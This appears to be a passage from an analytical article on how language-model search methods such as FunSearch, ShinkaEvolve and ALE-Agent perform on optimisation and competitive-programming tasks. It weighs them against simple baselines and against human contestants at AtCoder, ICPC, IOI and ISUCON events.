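Yuksekgonul and colleagues sampled 25,600 independent programs from gpt-oss-120b. The best scored 554,171 on the fishing problem, which beats ALE-Agent's result and would have placed fourth. This is impressive for plain sampling, but hard to interpret without knowing whether those attempts also started from ALE-Agent's program. If they did, sampling added about 3,500 points to a program that was already in fifth place, while TTT-Discover added over 16,000.

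TTT-Discover had no such head start on a production-planning problem from a later AtCoder contest, but it again beat the best human score. The best of 25,600 independent programs fell 9% short.

An experiment on a different task, writing fast code for graphics chips, separates training from the reuse of earlier programs. Lower times are better:

| Method | Best running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|
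| Independent samples | 5,352 |
| Training, no reuse of earlier programs | 5,274 |
| Reuse of earlier programs, no training | 2,061 |
| Both | 1,203 |
| Best human entry | 1,371 |

Building on good programs brought most of the gain. Training alone achieved almost nothing, but adding it to this reuse raised the result from below the best human's to above it. This is only one task, and the authors concede that more tuning might have helped the weaker variants.

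Gideoni and colleagues found less benefit from elaborate searches. They compared ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems, at $20 per problem. One method, which draws programs independently, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four. The other works in rounds and shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, without favouring high scorers. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. On ten AtCoder problems, with 50 programs per method, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight, although one did poorly on the fishing problem.

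Fifty programs is a small number, and a search that builds on its own successes needs time to improve. The researchers also had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per mathematical problem. Lange and colleagues, however, found that choosing parents by fitness did better than random search. Still, these results make it risky to credit a selection method for a good score without testing the simple alternative. Veličković and colleagues compare their evolved functions only with the starting functions. The long chains of improvements behind their best functions suggest that reusing earlier programs mattered, but they don't show how well 10,500 independent attempts would have scored.

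ALE-Agent's own tests have a similar problem. When Imajuku and colleagues replaced a single line of revisions with the broad search, using the same model, the agent's average performance on ten contests rose from 1,264 to 1,879 on AtCoder's rating scale. But the cost per problem rose from $11 to $100, so the broad search also had many more attempts.

The way people set up the problem may matter more than any of this. One of the mathematical problems Gideoni and colleagues studied was to lower an upper bound. In the usual formulation, every method improved the known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After they reformulated the problem by hand so that programs could search a wider class of functions, every method reached 0.3482, a gain about twenty times as large. In the contest work, the human-written backbone limits the search in the same way.

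### How much depends on the model

EvoTune, an earlier method that trains the model during the search, can be compared more directly with FunSearch. In *Algorithm Discovery with LLMs*, Surina, Mansouri and colleagues (2025) alternated a FunSearch-style search with training the model to prefer the better program in each pair. They used three small models of 1 to 3.8 billion parameters and ran each experiment ten times. The table gives the average distance from the optimum for the best 50 programs on new test inputs, after 22,400 samples.

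| Problem | Model | FunSearch | EvoTune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin packing | Llama 3.2 1B | 3.77 | 3.21 |
| Bin packing | Phi 3.5 Mini | 3.19 | 2.80 |
| Bin packing | Granite 3.1 2B | 2.97 | 2.82 |
| Travelling salesman | Llama 3.2 1B | 2.572 | 2.566 |
| Travelling salesman | Phi 3.5 Mini | 2.611 | 2.575 |
| Travelling salesman | Granite 3.1 2B | 2.548 | 2.534 |
| Placing blocks on a grid | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.148 | 0.126 |
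| Placing blocks on a grid | Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.131 | 0.121 |
| Placing blocks on a grid | Granite 3.1 2B | 0.118 | 0.113 |

Training helped in all nine cases, though only slightly on the travelling salesman problem. The comparison holds the number of samples equal but leaves out the extra compute used for training. The choice of model mattered at least as much. On bin packing, switching from Llama to Granite without training it improved the result more than training Llama did. This appears to conflict with the original FunSearch finding that the exact model made little difference, although models this small may have more trouble writing useful code.

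### A two-number rule for bin packing

When a search produces a better program, the improvement may still come from something simple. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) re-examines two functions from the original FunSearch work. In the version of bin packing it studies, items arrive one at a time, and the program must put each into a bin of fixed capacity, using as few bins as possible. The standard "best fit" rule picks the fullest bin with enough room.

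In one of the test cases, bins hold 150 units and items measure 20 to 100. If an item of 50 arrives and a bin has 65 units left, best fit puts it there, leaving 15 units that no later item can use. It would be better to keep the bin for an item of 60 to 65 and put this one elsewhere. Herrmann and Pallez turned this into a rule with two numbers, *a* and *b*. If an item would leave at most *a* units in some bin, it goes in the bin where it fits most tightly. Otherwise it goes in a bin that would still have at least *b* units free, or in a new bin if there is none.

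With *a* = 5 and *b* = 24, the rule beat FunSearch's function by an average of 0.71% and beat best fit by 2.71%. In the other test case, which has a different distribution of sizes, a variant with *a* = 1 and *b* = 21 beat FunSearch's function by 0.12%. Finding good values took minutes on a laptop, while FunSearch needed up to millions of language-model queries. Changing *a* and *b* also adapts the rule to other distributions, whereas the evolved functions did badly when the distribution changed.

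The first evolved function was fairly easy to understand, and several of its branches had no effect. The second subtracts the rating of the previous bin in the list from each bin's rating. Herrmann and Pallez could work out what it did only by testing it as a black box. They conclude that the search optimised performance without contributing a new concept.

That seems slightly harsh. They found their rule by studying the evolved functions, and they admit that knowing something better than best fit existed may have helped. A search that proves an improvement is possible is useful, even if people then find a simpler way to get it.

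The fishing function would suit the same treatment. Its three ideas are easy to state, so a person could write them as a short formula and let an ordinary numerical optimiser choose the weights. If the resulting formula matched the evolved function, the language model's contribution would be suggesting the ideas, and most of the remaining search would have been compute-heavy tuning.

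## Human-AI collaboration and later contests

Veličković and colleagues describe human-AI collaboration as important to their success because, in their account, people are good at structuring a solver and the search is good at finding scoring functions. They wrote the backbones themselves, and say that the five first places were "beyond reach" for them without AI.

Veličković also presented the work at seminars. MERL's abstract for his February 2025 seminar calls it "the first known AI-assisted top-tier result in competitive programming". AIVO's *TILOS Seminar* (2025) lists an online talk with the same title on 16 April for TILOS, a US research institute that works on optimisation. The qualifier "AI-assisted" is important, and the placings were retrospective.

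### What the experiment compares

The difference between a backbone's scores with the starting function and with the evolved one measures what the search added. However, the researchers sometimes revised a backbone after studying FunSearch's output, so the baseline score may be slightly higher than it would have been if they had written the backbone alone.

A bigger problem is that the researchers deliberately kept the starting functions simple. One returned 1 for every option, which a competitor trying to win would have improved. The simple functions held some solvers back much more than others. The 2018 backbone began below the 20th percentile, and the 2022 one above the 90th. The researchers don't report the test needed to compare the search with human effort, in which programmers would spend the same two hours improving the function by hand, with the same evaluator and plenty of machines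 for trying out constants.

They also didn't ask Gemini to write a backbone. The experiment therefore measures how much search improves a human-written solver, but not whether a human had to write it. The original FunSearch had done better with a fixed skeleton than without one, which is some indirect evidence that people mattered in 2024. ALE-Agent later reached a fifth-place score on the fishing problem without a human backbone, but it used a stronger model.

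The claim that first place was beyond the researchers is probably true of a real contest, since thousands of teams entered most of these rounds and hardly any could expect to win five out of eight. Without a deadline, however, a competent group might have beaten some of those scores by hand, given several weeks and the chance to read about the winners' methods.

### A human team that used evolved code

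The 2025 ICFP Programming Contest is better evidence for collaboration because it was live. Its rules did not limit team size, programming languages or AI tools. Takuya Akiba, a research scientist at Sakana AI, was on the winning team, Team Unagi, and describes how the team used ShinkaEvolve.

The task was to map an unknown maze from ambiguous hints with as few queries as possible. The team encoded everything it knew about a maze as one large logical formula and gave it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy such a formula. Any solution was a maze that fitted all the hints so far. The solver's running time depended heavily on how the team wrote the formula. A team member had devised a good encoding, but it was too slow for large mazes.

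The team gave ShinkaEvolve the Rust code for the encoding and asked it to minimise the solver's running time. After 320 trials, which cost about $60, the time for an 18-room maze had fallen from 2.86 seconds to 0.44, and for a 24-room maze from 127 seconds to 13. The solver could now also handle 30-room mazes in a realistic amount of time, which had been impossible before, and the team used the new code in its submissions.

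The original encoding directly specified which door of one room connected to which door of another. The most useful change in the evolved code was to add variables for only which room each door led to. If a 24-room maze has six doors per room, a door could connect to any of 144 doors but lead to only 24 rooms, so the solver can determine the room first and then the exact door. Team members later used the same idea in solvers they wrote by hand for other problems.

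This case is more convincing than most of the Hash Code ones. The search started from an encoding that a strong programmer had already worked on, and it found an idea that people could reuse, unlike a threshold that suits one list of servers. People also decided where in their solver a search would help. But Akiba works for the company that makes ShinkaEvolve and doesn't estimate where the team would have finished without it. A tenfold speed-up could add many points or only a few.

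### An agent that won by itself

On 14 December 2025, ALE-Agent entered AHC 058 live, with special permission, and finished ahead of all 804 human participants. According to Sakana AI, it worked autonomously throughout the four-hour contest. It made a total of 4,773 calls to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the run cost about $1,300.

Entrants had to plan 500 steps of investment in machines that produce apples and machines that build other machines. The problem's author, Hiroomi Nochide, expected people to choose an overall plan with a greedy algorithm or something similar and then refine its details with simulated annealing. ALE-Agent followed roughly this pattern, but its annealing could also rebuild large parts of the plan at once by running a greedy method again. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees the contest series at AtCoder, explained that this helped because a program that changes only one investment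 at a time can rarely switch to a different overall strategy, so it tends to get stuck with a poor one.

Nochide had expected the problem to be hard for language models because a good greedy solution needed insight from experiments. The agent's logs contained no sign of that insight, and Nochide still considered people better at the greedy part. Nochide thought the agent won by combining reasoning with an enormous number of trials, which led it to an annealing method the author had not anticipated.

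That partly supports the division of labour Veličković and colleagues proposed, with people better at insight and machines better at trying variations. But the agent won the contest without a person supplying the insight, even though its own was weaker.

ALE-Agent won a contest, but Sakana AI calculated its rating over all its contests as 2592, which would put it 66th among active entrants.

### The AtCoder finals

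AtCoder's strongest entrants meet in Tokyo each year for the World Tour Finals. The finals have a heuristic division for combinatorial problems and an algorithm division for problems with exact answers. The rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025) gave finalists ten hours to work on one problem, with at least five minutes between submissions. AtCoder then used new inputs to determine the final ranking. OpenAI sponsored the event and entered one of its models.

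Research in Poland (2025) reports that the task involved robot navigation on a 30-by-30 grid. The model worked without human help for the full ten hours, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. It led for most of the contest, but Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, overtook it near the end. PC Gamer's *'Humanity has prevailed (for now!)' says former OpenAI employee* (2025) gives the final scores as about 1.81 trillion for Dębiak and 1.65 trillion for the model, a margin of 9.5%.

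The heuristic final of July 2026 lasted two days. AtCoder offered an extra 600,000 yen to anyone who won the contest and beat OpenAI's system, according to its *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026). Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organisers chose a problem they thought would favour people. But OpenAI's system won easily. Dębiak said it had "completely demolished" the human competitors, and guessed that they would have needed at least a few more days to match its score.

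The algorithm final followed a day later. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists five problems worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points. OpenAI's system solved all five within the seven hours, for the maximum score of 8,300. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the best human scored 4,300 and that no human solved the third or fifth problem. The system had no internet access and took about three hours to solve the fourth problem.

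These contests were fairer tests than the Hash Code comparison because the AI had to work on new problems live and within the organisers' time limit, but they still didn't equalise computing power. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, described the 2026 algorithm system as a model with a small amount of surrounding software that lets it use more computation while solving a problem.

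The contests also compared AI with people who did not have the same AI. Testing whether collaboration still helps would require entering the system twice, once alone and once with a strong programmer directing it. After the 2026 finals, whether collaboration helps matters more than whether people can win without AI. If Dębiak had directed the system, he might have noticed a promising approach that it had missed, or he might only have slowed it down.

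### Two judgements from 2024

When Veličković and colleagues wrote their paper, the highest reported Codeforces rating for an AI system was below 1,900, while Gennady Korotkevich, the top human, had passed 4,000. By the usual Elo formula, a gap of 2,100 points gives the weaker side about one chance in 180,000 of finishing ahead. This is not a literal prediction, but it shows how far ahead the best people seemed. The researchers thought AI would need "further breakthroughs" to reach that level in contests with exact answers.

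Twenty months later, OpenAI's system won the algorithm final. Ginsburg (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, reports a system that scored 535.4 out of 600 on the 2026 problems of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary-school students. The best human scored 498.27, and a gold medal required 361.12. The system worked during the event under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants.

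In 2024, Veličković and colleagues attributed most of the progress up to then to better base models, better selection of training data and more computation when answering. The IOI work took much the same approach, training models on 22,000 selected problems and then using a procedure called GenCorrect to generate, evaluate and revise many solutions. On the 2025 IOI problems, training raised a smaller model's score from 130 to 291, and GenCorrect raised it to 468, above the gold threshold of 438.3.

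Writing, testing and revising code in a loop improved that model's performance slightly more than the extra training did. FunSearch depends on a similar loop. The IOI also gives partial credit, unlike most exact-answer contests, which may have helped too. Still, the judgement about breakthroughs looks too cautious, since known methods got much further than the researchers expected.

They were also only roughly right that combinatorial contests would be easier for AI. In 2025, OpenAI's model came second in the heuristic final, while its models were not yet good enough for the algorithm division, according to Understanding AI. But in the same year, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the ICPC World Finals, the leading contest for university teams, where problems also have exact answers, as in the algorithm division. By July 2026, any head start in combinatorial contests had shrunk to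 a day.

Veličković and colleagues also argued that finding better functions than those from the two-hour searches, but still within two hours, was an engineering challenge and no longer a research one, because they now knew such functions existed.

More machines would let a search try more changes at once, but they would help only up to a point because some changes have to be made in order. The function from 2015 took two hours and 15 successive changes, an average of eight minutes each. If every program in that chain had run for the full half-hour limit, the 15 changes would have taken seven and a half hours.

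Later systems became much faster at finding good programs. ALE-Agent took first place in the provisional standings with its first submission, two hours into AHC 058. ShinkaEvolve improved the maze encoding in 320 trials, whereas FunSearch went through about 10,500 programs in two hours. These were different tasks, so the numbers don't show how much faster the later systems were, but they make the researchers' optimism about contest time limits look reasonable. Calling the speedup engineering is more doubtful, because much of it probably came from better language models, which took research to make.

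### What remains for contestants

After his 2025 victory, Dębiak was asked whether he might be the last human to win the title. "That's probable", he told Devlin (2025) in *Humans are still better at competitive coding than AI*, adding that he would prefer not to be, mostly because he liked the competitions. According to Understanding AI, the 2026 finals were probably people's last realistic chance to beat the top AI models.

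The finalists' answers to a questionnaire before the 2026 heuristic final suggest that they, too, had noticed AI's strength as a competitor. In AtCoder's *【AWTF2026】Heuristic_English* (2026), the Georgian finalist nikaj gave the aim "Not letting AI win". The finalist yosupo, who had finished second to ALE-Agent in AHC 058, said that ChatGPT Pro had joined the list of programmers they respected. Others gave reasons for competing that don't depend on outperforming AI. The finalist bowwowforeach had wanted to program but had nothing to make, and contests supplied the topics. Another, terry_u16, who also plays fighting games, wondered whether the attraction was simply competing with others.

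Where the rules allow AI, people can still contribute a lot before the contest begins. In ISUCON, a Japanese contest, teams have eight hours to make a web service run faster. The organisers of the 2026 edition did not restrict AI use, and whywaita (2026) explains in *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評* that they put more into the problem than in earlier years because they expected entrants to cope.

The winner, kawasy, had spent more than three months building software to direct Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which then worked for the whole eight hours without help. The blogger laiso (2026), in *ISUCON2026をClaude Codeが優勝したらしい*, considers that preparation the essential part. Kawasy tested different tools on past contest problems, wrote new practice problems and designed the loop that evaluated the agent's changes. Veličković and colleagues had also written an evaluator for each Hash Code problem,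 but kawasy had to prepare one for a problem that only the organisers had seen.
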